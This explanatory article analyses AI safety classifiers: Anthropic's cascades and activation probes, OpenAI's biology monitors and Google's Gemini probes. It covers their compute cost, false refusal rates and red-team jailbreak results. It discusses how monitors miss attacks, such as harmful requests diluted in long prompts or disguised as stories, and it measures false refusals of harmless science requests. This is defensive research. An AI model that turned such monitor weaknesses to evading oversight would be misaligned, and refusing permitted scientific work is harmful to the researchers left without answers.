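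In the red-team test, attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. The close match is partly luck, because with only five vulnerabilities in this system and two in the other, the true rates could differ severalfold. Together, the two systems had seven vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all three systems were equally strong, a difference at least this large in favour of the exchange classifiers would occur by chance about 8% of the time. This is better evidence than the first comparison alone, but still not conclusive.

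Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test between the two campaigns. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and grading lists for practice, and increased the rewards for universal and detailed jailbreaks. These changes should have helped the attackers. But queries no longer used up participants' credits, which may have encouraged more casual attempts and lowered the number of vulnerabilities per query.

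It is also unclear how much the cascade reduced protection. The second stage used a newer model than the earlier exchange classifier, and any improvement from that model could have offset attacks that the first stage missed. A red-team test of the second stage alone would separate the two effects, but the researchers didn't report one.

No bounty participant found a single jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools. Vulnerabilities took 33 hours to find on average, less than with the single exchange classifier.

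### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI had already deployed a two-stage system with a different first stage. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards on a product that browses the web and runs programs for its users. A fast classifier first checks whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model assigns it to a category of biological threat and determines whether the user may see it. The system checks user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

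OpenAI published the recall and precision of each stage. Recall is the share of relevant content that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Identify content related to biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Identify weapons-related or high-risk dual-use content within biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

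About a quarter of the content the topic classifier escalates has nothing to do with biology, which wastes some computing power but doesn't cause a refusal by itself. The classifier also misses 4% of biology content, which the reasoning monitor then never checks. OpenAI chose the threshold to limit these misses, requiring a recall of at least 95%.

The reasoning monitor's errors affect users directly, and about 35% of its flags in the test were wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that the system would sometimes block safe uses because the company had prioritized high recall. The test results don't apply to ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline examples of dual-use biology. The topic classifier's test used content resembling production traffic, so multiplying the two recall figures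 wouldn't give the whole system's recall.

Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt, while OpenAI's looks for a particular subject. Identifying the subject is usually easier, and a topic classifier doesn't need to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. But every biology question is supposed to go to the reasoning monitor, whether or not it is suspicious. The amount of computing needed therefore depends on the share of traffic that concerns biology, which OpenAI didn't publish. If that share were 3%, the published recall and precision imply that the topic classifier would escalate about 3.9% of all traffic.

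A topic filter also becomes less useful as the list of restricted subjects grows. It works well for biology if few people ask about biology, but if the restricted subject were computer security, it would escalate a large share of traffic on a product for programmers. A first stage that looks for suspicious exchanges should escalate fewer harmless ones, though it has to make a harder judgment.

OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card, published the following month, that it was using the same two models on all traffic to the reasoning versions of GPT-5. It repeated the earlier test results instead of running the tests again. Reusing the results is reasonable for identifying the topic of a user's message, but GPT-5 may write its answers differently from the model guarded in the earlier tests, and the old results don't cover that difference.

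OpenAI had outsiders attack the new combination. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on it and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for weapons development and that its monitor would have blocked all three. In a larger campaign run through the testing company Gray Swan, attackers submitted 277 jailbreak reports. OpenAI itself reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had inside information about the safeguards, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was fixing that jailbreak when it published the card.

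By 2026, OpenAI had extended the design to chemistry and computer security. For GPT-5.6, it reported an early recall of 93.5% on prompts from testers attempting tasks related to new kinds of biological threat. This figure is for the safeguards as a whole, so it isn't comparable with the reasoning monitor's 83.8%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a change to the first stage to reduce missed content. OpenAI now runs several topic classifiers, including some that use the guarded model's internal activations, and escalates the content if any of them flags it. If two classifiers each missed 4% of relevant content, together they would miss 0.16% if their errors were independent, but still 4% if their errors were identical. Using different kinds of classifier makes identical errors less likely, but escalating whenever any classifier flags something also means escalating more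 harmless content.

For some higher-risk uses, the system pauses the answer while a separate check looks for harmful content, and resumes if the check finds none. This prevents the user from reading harmful text before this second stage finishes, but it occasionally interrupts a harmless answer.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the BioTIER benchmark. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the best systems refuse over 90% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. The Astra card gives results for the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, which may include more than the high-risk prompts.

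| Guarded model | Requests it should refuse: refused | Harmless requests: refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

The newer system refused many more of the requests it should refuse, but also nearly five times as many harmless ones. The new first stage may not be responsible for either change, because the test counts the model's own refusals as well as the monitor's blocks. When OpenAI tested the models without their monitors on a different set of harmless biology requests, Sol refused 1.1% and Astra refused 2.2%. So at least some of the extra false refusals probably came from the model itself.

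## Reading the guarded model's own activations

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade took about three-quarters of the cascade's compute, because a separate language model had to process every exchange from the beginning. The guarded model already has to process the same text to answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes the results of that processing as input, so it needs very little extra computation.

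### The linear probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each token, every layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. If the model can answer a disguised question about nerve agents, its activations probably reflect the subject, whatever words the user chose.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

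$$z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

This is the same calculation as in the value head of Anthropic's 2025 output classifier, with trained weights $W$ and a constant $b$. Here $\psi_t$, the list of activations at token $t$, comes from the guarded model, so Anthropic doesn't have to run a separate classifier to get it. The score $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

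The activations can come from one layer or several. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* experiments, Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list. Since the probe only multiplies and adds, $z_t$ is the sum of one contribution from each layer, plus $b$. If a model's three layers contributed 0.2, −0.5 and 2.8, and $b$ were −1, then $z_t$ would be 1.5 and the score 0.82.

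### The cost of a probe

Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a probe on $L$ layers with $d$ activations each needs $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model with 27 billion parameters. By their figures, it has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe on all of them needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 8 billion, at two operations per parameter, or about 21,000 times as many.

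The layer count and the width in this example are wrong. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, according to Ji (2025) in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog. The 46 layers match the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 4,608 according to Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024). That model also has 32 attention heads of size 128, which multiply to 4,096, so the researchers may have taken the wrong number from an old configuration.

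| Source of the dimensions | Layers | Width | Probe operations per token | Separate classifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 46 | 4,096 | 376,832 | 21,000 times as many |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 4,608 | 423,936 | 19,000 times as many |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 666,624 | 12,000 times as many |

The 8 billion figure is also slightly high. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), about 3.2 billion of the smaller model's parameters are outside its vocabulary table and image encoder. Counting only those gives 6.4 billion operations and a ratio of about 9,600. These corrections don't change the conclusion, because even with the right dimensions, the probe adds only about 0.001% to the roughly 54 billion operations that Gemma 3 27B needs for each token.

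A probe also causes almost no delay, because its score is ready as soon as the guarded model has processed the token. A separate classifier needs at least one more pass through a model.

When the earlier turns of a conversation come from the cache, the guarded model doesn't recompute their activations, so the system presumably has to save the probe's running score too. With the method described below, that score is a single number.

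### Anthropic's first experiments

Anthropic's researchers published their first results on this approach in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They studied only prompts, which account for most of the computing cost. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of which tried to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises, some of them absent from the training data, and 2,500 successful attacks from earlier red-teaming. The guarded model belonged to the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

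The team compared three kinds of probe:

- The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and produces one score.
- The moving-average probe uses the same weights but scores every token, smooths the scores and takes the highest.
- The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and uses the activations at the last token. The guarded model has to process the extra question, so this probe costs more.

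They also tried a method between a probe and a full classifier, in which they copied the guarded model's final layer and trained only the copy to detect harmful prompts. The classifier reuses the results of all the earlier layers, and the model that answers the user stays unchanged.

The separate classifiers trained for comparison used from 0.6% to 25% as much compute as the guarded model. The performance measure covered false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

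| Method | Assumed overhead | Detected attacks about as well as |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | A separate classifier costing 25% |

Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret, so the figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrations rather than measurements.

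Retraining more layers (2, 4, 8 or 16) brought no clear improvement. On data like the training set, the classifiers with retrained final layers performed about as poorly as much smaller models, but they did far better than those models on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers think this is because the classifiers build on a larger model, which generalizes better. If so, a developer who compared classifiers only on data like the training set would underrate this method.

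The comparison may make the reused activations look better than they are, because the small separate classifiers came from models trained on an amount of data proportional to their size. According to the 2025 post, more data would have improved them. A more serious limitation for security is that the attackers whose prompts appear in the test had been trying to defeat other classifiers on other Claude models, so nobody had looked for weaknesses in the probes. A probe might do worse under direct attack, partly because it depends on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

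### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

For the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues extended the probe to replies and changed how they trained it. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but a probe that guards a streamed reply must give a score after every token.

The probe's training labels came from a large classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, which gave each exchange a probability of being harmful. Yes-or-no labels from the usual synthetic data worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the training data didn't improve the probe.

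A streamed reply ends at the first score above the threshold, so one odd token could block a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's raw output over the latest $M = 16$ tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

At run time they used an exponential moving average instead:

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\, e_{t-1}.$$

Each new value mixes the latest output with the previous average, so older tokens gradually lose influence. The system stores only one number per conversation, whereas a 16-token window requires storing the last 16 outputs.

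To see the effect, suppose the probe's output on ordinary text is −4 and the system blocks at a score of 0.5, which corresponds to an output of 0. A chemical name then produces a single output of +8. The 16-token average becomes

$$\frac{15 \times (-4) + 8}{16} = -3.25,$$

which is a score of 0.04. In a second case, the text becomes dangerous and the output stays at +4 from then on. The table gives both cases, with $\alpha = 1/8$ chosen for illustration.

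| | No averaging | Mean of 16 tokens | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score after one token at +8 | 0.9997, blocked | 0.04, allowed | 0.08, allowed |
| Tokens at +4 before the system blocks | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The price of averaging is a delay of a few words before the system stops a harmful reply. The value of $\alpha$ also matters. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting in the 2025 post, the single spike would raise the moving average to +2 and block the reply. (The 2025 probe avoided some of this by averaging scores between 0 and 1 instead of raw outputs, so one token could never add more than 0.5.)

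Cunningham and colleagues tested several window lengths and found that about 16 tokens worked best. Shorter windows presumably leave too many isolated spikes, and longer ones dilute short harmful passages.

### Harmless openings with harmful endings

Suppose two training exchanges begin with the same account of how factories press castor oil. One, labeled harmless, continues with safety advice for workers, and the other, labeled harmful, continues with instructions for extracting ricin. The probe gets identical activations during the shared opening, so it must give identical scores there even though the labels differ.

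If every token counts equally, the probe's loss at a token in the opening is $-\ln p$ for the harmful exchange and $-\ln(1-p)$ for the harmless one. The sum is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on plainly innocent text. A few such passages could cause false refusals.

The researchers solved this by giving each token a weight that depends on how harmful the probe currently rates it:

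$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

As in the loss for the 2025 output classifier, $y$ is the label and $T$ is the number of tokens. The weights add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest outputs. At a very high temperature, all tokens count equally.

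For example, if an exchange has four scored positions with averaged outputs of −4, −4, −4 and +3, the last position gets a weight of 0.997 and the first three share the remaining 0.003.

| True label | Average loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to score the harmless opening low and the harmful ending high. Equal weights would still penalize it heavily for the low scores, while softmax weights barely would. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have cut off the reply. The three correct scores offset much of that error under equal weights, but almost none of it under softmax weights.

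A probe that rates everything harmless has a high loss on harmful exchanges. If all four outputs were −4 in such an exchange, each position would get a weight of one quarter and the loss would be 4.02, so training would raise the score at one or more positions.

Giving more weight to all confident predictions, whether harmful or harmless, would bring back the original problem, because the probe's confident and correct scores on the opening would count against it again.

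Sharma and colleagues dealt with the same issue in the 2025 output classifier by gradually shifting the training target towards the highest score so far. Cunningham and colleagues tried that method on the probe, along with a version that used the highest score from the start. Both let more attacks through than the softmax weights did.

### Tests on red-team exchanges

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers had tried to get information about CBRN weapons. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data. The researchers compared the probe with the cascade's two classifiers, the small one from the second stage and the extra-small one from the first. They set all three thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

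The probe let through fewer attacks than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the small one, which is surprisingly good for a weighted sum. In the 2025 experiments, a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used a few percent as much compute as the guarded model.

Ablation tests, in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time, suggest where the improvement came from. A probe trained with neither averaging nor softmax weights let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The number of layers also made a substantial difference. A probe on all layers had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

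The researchers note that the 1.4% figure may understate the attack success rate, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if the user might already have received harmful text by then. Some of the 7,000 attempts may also have been too garbled to produce a harmful answer from any model. The test used stored attacks, so nobody was adjusting prompts in response to the probe's decisions.

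Cunningham and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A probe used alone in place of the small classifier could therefore save nearly all of the computation and leave the average refusal rate unchanged, but refuse biologists and chemists more often. The problem is much less serious in a cascade, where a flag from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

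### Combining a probe with a classifier

A probe can also contribute to the final decision. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of the two raw outputs:

$$z_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha z_{\text{probe}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

(This $\alpha$ is different from the one in the moving average.) Suppose the system blocks when the output is above 0. The classifier gives one attack −1, and the probe gives it +3. For another attack, the outputs are reversed. Either detector alone would miss one of the attacks, but an equally weighted average gives both +1, so the system blocks both.

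This works only if the two make different mistakes. If each output contains random error with variance $s^2$ and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the average has variance

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\, s^2.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. At 0.5, it removes 25%.

Combining the probe with the small classifier let substantially fewer attacks through than either did alone. Combining the small and extra-small classifiers brought only a modest gain, although it takes far more computation than adding the probe. To find out why, the researchers compared how the detectors ranked jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious, and the probe's ranking agreed less with the small classifier's than the extra-small classifier's did. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably arises because the classifiers are separate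 language models that start from the text, while the probe starts from the guarded model's interpretation of it.

The researchers chose $\alpha$ for each pair using the same attacks they reported results on, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. The effect is probably small for the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights were already close to the best setting.

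They then ran the small classifier only when the probe's score was high enough, and in those cases averaged the two outputs. On the test data, this let fewer attacks through than running the small classifier on everything, and used about a hundredth of the computation. The probe itself uses almost no computation, so the classifier must have run on about 1% of the traffic. In production, the classifier ran on about 5.5%, so the reduction in computation was smaller.

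### Very long prompts and Google's probes for Gemini

Anthropic cut the exchanges in its probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens. That is barely longer than the average Claude.ai prompt, and some models accept a million tokens. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes can fail almost completely on long inputs. They trained probes on activations from a single layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They considered only prompts, not replies.

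The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in large amounts of code, at the start, at the end or just before the last block. A linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

This happens because ordinary text dilutes the harmful request's effect on the average. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each with an output of +4, and each token of ordinary text has an output of −2. With 50 tokens of ordinary text around the request, the average is +2. With 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around it, the average is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 for harmless code alone.

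An attention probe still missed 87.88% of the long attacks, even though it learns to give some tokens more weight than others and so should be able to favor the request. Every token gets some weight, and hundreds of thousands of small weights can outweigh a few large ones.

Anthropic's 2025 moving-average probe avoids dilution by taking the highest score. But a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to score high by mistake. In Google's tests, this design missed only 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 13.55% of long, harmless coding prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, though the published percentages imply that the test included only 61 of them.

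Kramár and colleagues got a better balance by combining the two ideas. Their preferred probe first passes the activations at each token $j$ through a small neural network, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe. The network's output gives the token a value $v_j$ and an attention weight $a_j$. The probe then calculates a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

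$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

Text outside the window can't dilute the average, and one odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the highest single value. (The formula shows one attention head, and the probe uses ten by default.)

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short harmless security questions flagged |
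|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 11.41% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 16.78% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 10.07% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 7.04% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 14.09% |

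The attention probe worked well after training on long prompts, so its design could handle them. But this training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory.

These results may somewhat understate how well linear probes can work. On public data sets, the team's linear probe did much worse than a similar linear method from earlier research, which the researchers think happened because they tuned their training procedure for larger probes. They also didn't test Anthropic's 2026 probe, which uses every layer and a different loss. Neither point changes the dilution problem, which affects any detector that averages over a whole prompt.

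The last column of the table shows that the ten-token probe flagged about half as many harmless security questions as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when instructed to act as a classifier. Probes therefore don't always refuse more specialist requests than language models do, despite the false refusals that Anthropic reported. However, Anthropic compared its probe with classifiers trained for the job, while Google gave Flash only instructions.

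The ten-token probe missed 42.46% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, compared with 20.65% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Google also combined a probe with a language model, Flash. The team used the probe to classify prompts that were clearly attacks or clearly harmless, and sent only the uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it favours systems with few false alarms.

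These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in its public Gemini products.

### A new probe for every model

A probe needs the guarded model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use one. A company that buys access to Claude or Gemini through an API gets text back and can't attach its own probe, but it could attach one to an open model running on its own computers. A text classifier such as Llama Guard doesn't need activations, so it can check the output of any model.

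A probe also works for only one model. An all-layer probe has about 212,000 weights on Gemma 2 27B and 333,000 on Gemma 3 27B, so a probe trained on one wouldn't fit the other. Two models with the same number and size of layers would still represent the same subject with different patterns of activations, and further training can shift a model's patterns enough to make its old probe unreliable. Anthropic used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for its experiments and had to train another for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

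Most of the computation in retraining goes to running the guarded model on the training data to get the activations. Storing them is difficult. At two bytes per number, the activations from every layer of Gemma 3 27B take up about 13 gigabytes for a single exchange of 20,000 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving stored activations in and out of the chips' fast memory took far longer than recomputing them. They therefore recomputed the activations during training and trained several versions of the probe on them at once.

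The developer also has to set new thresholds and repeat the red-teaming for each probe. That work can't finish until the guarded model is final, so it falls in the last weeks before a release. The developer can reuse a separate classifier with the next model after fewer checks, which helps a company that releases new models every few months.

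## The combined system: cost, refusals and robustness measured together

Anthropic trained a new probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and combined it with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues, who published the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, call the combination their production-grade system. It uses far less computing than any of their earlier designs. The evidence that it also refuses fewer requests and resists attacks better is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

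### How the system decides

The probe scores every exchange while Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score passes an escalation threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two raw outputs:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In the earlier cascade, the first stage only determined whether the second stage would run. Here the probe's output also affects the final decision. In the invented cases below, the system escalates an exchange when the probe's output is above −5 and refuses when the combined output is above 0.

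| Probe | Classifier | Combined | Combined system | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −4 | −0.70 | Allows | Allows |
| +6 | −4 | +1.50 | Refuses | Allows |
| −1 | +3 | +0.80 | Refuses | Refuses |
| −4 | +3 | −0.85 | Allows | Refuses |

In the second case, a strong false alarm from the probe causes a refusal even though the classifier rates the exchange as harmless. In the fourth, the probe's output prevents a block that the classifier alone would have made. If the probe's output had stayed below −5, the classifier would not have run.

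The probe and classifier together stopped more of the stored attacks than the classifier did alone, so the extra attacks they caught outnumbered any that only the classifier alone would have stopped. False refusals are more of a worry for scientists, because the probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers do.

Each detector's influence on the combined score depends on both its weight and how widely its outputs vary, so weights of 0.55 and 0.45 don't necessarily give the two detectors nearly equal influence. If the probe's outputs typically ran from −10 to +10 and the classifier's from −5 to +5, the probe would have about 2.4 times as much influence.

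On production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of every million requests, about 55,000 would be escalated and about 500 would be refused, so more than 99% of escalated requests would go through.

### The computing cost

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The third column is calculated by assuming that the older design added 23.7% to the guarded model's computation, as in the 2025 paper. The other figures are the researchers' own.

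| System | Compute (older design = 100) | Added to the guarded model's cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

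The researchers' headline figure is that the new system uses 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older design and about eightfold compared with the cascade.

The eightfold figure is easy to reproduce. The cascade used about 0.43 times as much compute as running its second stage on everything. A probe costs almost nothing, so the new system's cost is essentially the 5.5% of traffic that goes to the classifier:

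$$\frac{0.43}{0.055} \approx 7.8.$$

This assumes that the Haiku 4.5 classifier uses the same amount of computing per exchange in both systems, and that escalated exchanges are of average length. The second assumption is doubtful, since a longer exchange gives the probe more chances to flag something. The researchers' other figures also cast doubt on it. They put the new classifier at about a third of the original exchange classifier's computing, or 50 on the table's scale, and 5.5% of 50 is 2.75, not 3.5. The gap could arise if an escalated exchange took about a quarter more computing than an average one, though rounding could also explain some of it.

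An overhead of 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8% of the guarded model's cost. Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 1%. The calculation assumes that the older design in the 2026 comparison had the same overhead as the 2025 system, although the 2026 version used a smaller model to check replies. It also assumes that the guarded model costs as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is reasonable because Sonnet 4.5 has the same list prices.

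A rough estimate from model prices gives a similar answer. A classifier priced like Claude 3.5 Haiku would add 23.8% to Sonnet's cost if it processed every exchange, but 1.3% if it processed only 5.5% of them.

Anthropic gives its 1% figure for a system "applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", which seems inconsistent with list prices. Opus 4 cost five times as much as Sonnet, so the older design would have added less than 5% to its cost. The new system, at 3.5% of the older design's overhead, would then add less than 0.2%. For it to add 1%, the older design would have had to add about 29%. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation. It may have measured computing directly instead of using prices, or taken only the length of the conversations from Opus 4. The overhead is small whether it is 1% or less than 0.2%.

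A million average Claude.ai requests would cost about $67,000 at Sonnet's prices. The older classifiers would add about $15,900, the cascade $4,400 and the production-grade system a little under $600.

Further cuts to the overhead would save little computing, so a developer might do better to use some of the computing already saved to improve accuracy. Escalating 11% of traffic instead of 5.5% would raise the overhead from about 0.8% to 1.7%. Replacing the second-stage classifier with one the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise it to about 3%, judging by the 2025 prices. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, larger classifiers generally refused fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of protection.

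### From 0.38% to 0.05%

According to Anthropic, the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% below the rate for its first classifiers. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in the 2025 paper, but those two figures measure different things.

Sharma and colleagues counted how many more refusals occurred with the classifiers than without them in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues counted the share of queries that the system flagged. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same classifier will normally have a lower rate per query than per conversation. If false refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would equal 0.38% per conversation when conversations averaged between seven and eight queries. False refusals tend to cluster on the same users, so conversations would have to be longer than that for the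 two rates to match. But the change of unit could still account for a good part of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

The 0.38-point increase was also too small to be statistically significant, so the 87% isn't a precise figure.

The 0.05% figure may differ from the rate in live use. Anthropic's post describes the measurement as "one month of deployment", but it was a shadow deployment, so the system blocked nothing, and people may behave differently when a classifier stops them. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question several times and trigger more flags, which would make the live rate higher. A refusal may also lead a user to drop the subject, which would lower the live rate by preventing flags in later exchanges. Sonnet 4.5 was already running other classifiers, which may have driven away some of the users most likely to be flagged.

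The 0.38 points were for chemical weapons alone. If the production-grade system covers more than that, the two headline figures understate its improvement.

The four-system table is a better basis for comparison because all its refusal rates are shares of production queries. The older design refused 0.073% of queries and the production-grade system 0.050%, a drop of about a third, but the cascade refused only 0.036%. Nearly all of the improvement came with the exchange classifier, and the switch to a probe seems to have reversed more than a third of it.

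Even this comparison is imperfect, because the first three rates come from each system's first week in production and the last comes from a month of shadow deployment. The systems also didn't all guard the same model, and a more capable model may attract more biologists. Differences in traffic alone could explain a gap of 140 refusals per million. Still, the probe performs poorly on harmless science and has a large weight in the final score, which is a good reason to expect some increase.

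If the new design accounts for the whole difference, it saves Anthropic about $3,900 per million requests compared with the cascade, at the 2025 prices, and refuses 140 more of them. The saving is about $28 per additional refusal. Whether that is worth it depends on who gets refused. Most users wouldn't notice, but a researcher midway through a long project would probably pay much more than $28 to avoid a refusal.

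### The tenfold claim of September 2025

In its announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by a factor of two since it released Claude Opus 4 in May. The announcement gives no false-positive rates. It also predates the shadow test by two months, so it can't be describing that test's result.

The factors match the table closely. A tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, the exchange classifier's refusal rate. Twice 0.038% is 0.076%, close to the older design's 0.073%. So the announcement's comparisons were probably with the 2025 paper's figure and with the separate classifiers that guarded Opus 4 at its release.

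If so, the factor of two is credible, because it compares two rates of the same kind. The factor of ten has the same weakness as the later 87%, because it starts from the 0.38 points. It would also mean that Anthropic had reached a refusal rate below the January paper's 0.05% before it introduced the probe, and that the probe brought a large saving in computing in exchange for a slightly higher refusal rate.

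### What one vulnerability in 198,000 queries shows

Anthropic again paid outside attackers to look for universal jailbreaks. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, which the researchers calculated by counting five-minute blocks of activity in usage logs. The attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack got passing answers to all eight questions.

This was an important test for the probe because nobody had attacked it directly in the earlier experiments. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its answers, and here attackers had a reason to try to manipulate both. They found only one high-risk attack in 1,736 hours, which is encouraging.

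Showing that the new system is stronger than earlier systems is much harder, because a single vulnerability is very little evidence. The table shows how many vulnerabilities attackers would be expected to find in 198,000 queries if the new system were as weak as each earlier one, and how likely they would be to find one or none by chance.

| If the new system were as weak as the | Expected vulnerabilities | Chance of finding one or none |
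|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 3.7 | 12% |
| Exchange classifier | 1.8 | 48% |
| Two-stage cascade | 1.7 | 48% |

For the older design, the calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of rare, independent events:

$$P(0 \text{ or } 1) = e^{-3.7}\,(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

The older design's rate is an estimate from 13 vulnerabilities, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance from 12% to about 15%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out luck. A somewhat longer test could have met that standard, since about 55,000 more queries without a second vulnerability would have brought the 12% figure below 5%.

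The comparison with the cascade is more informative because Anthropic used the same rules for both tests. The difference between the two results is close to what chance alone would produce, so it provides no real evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

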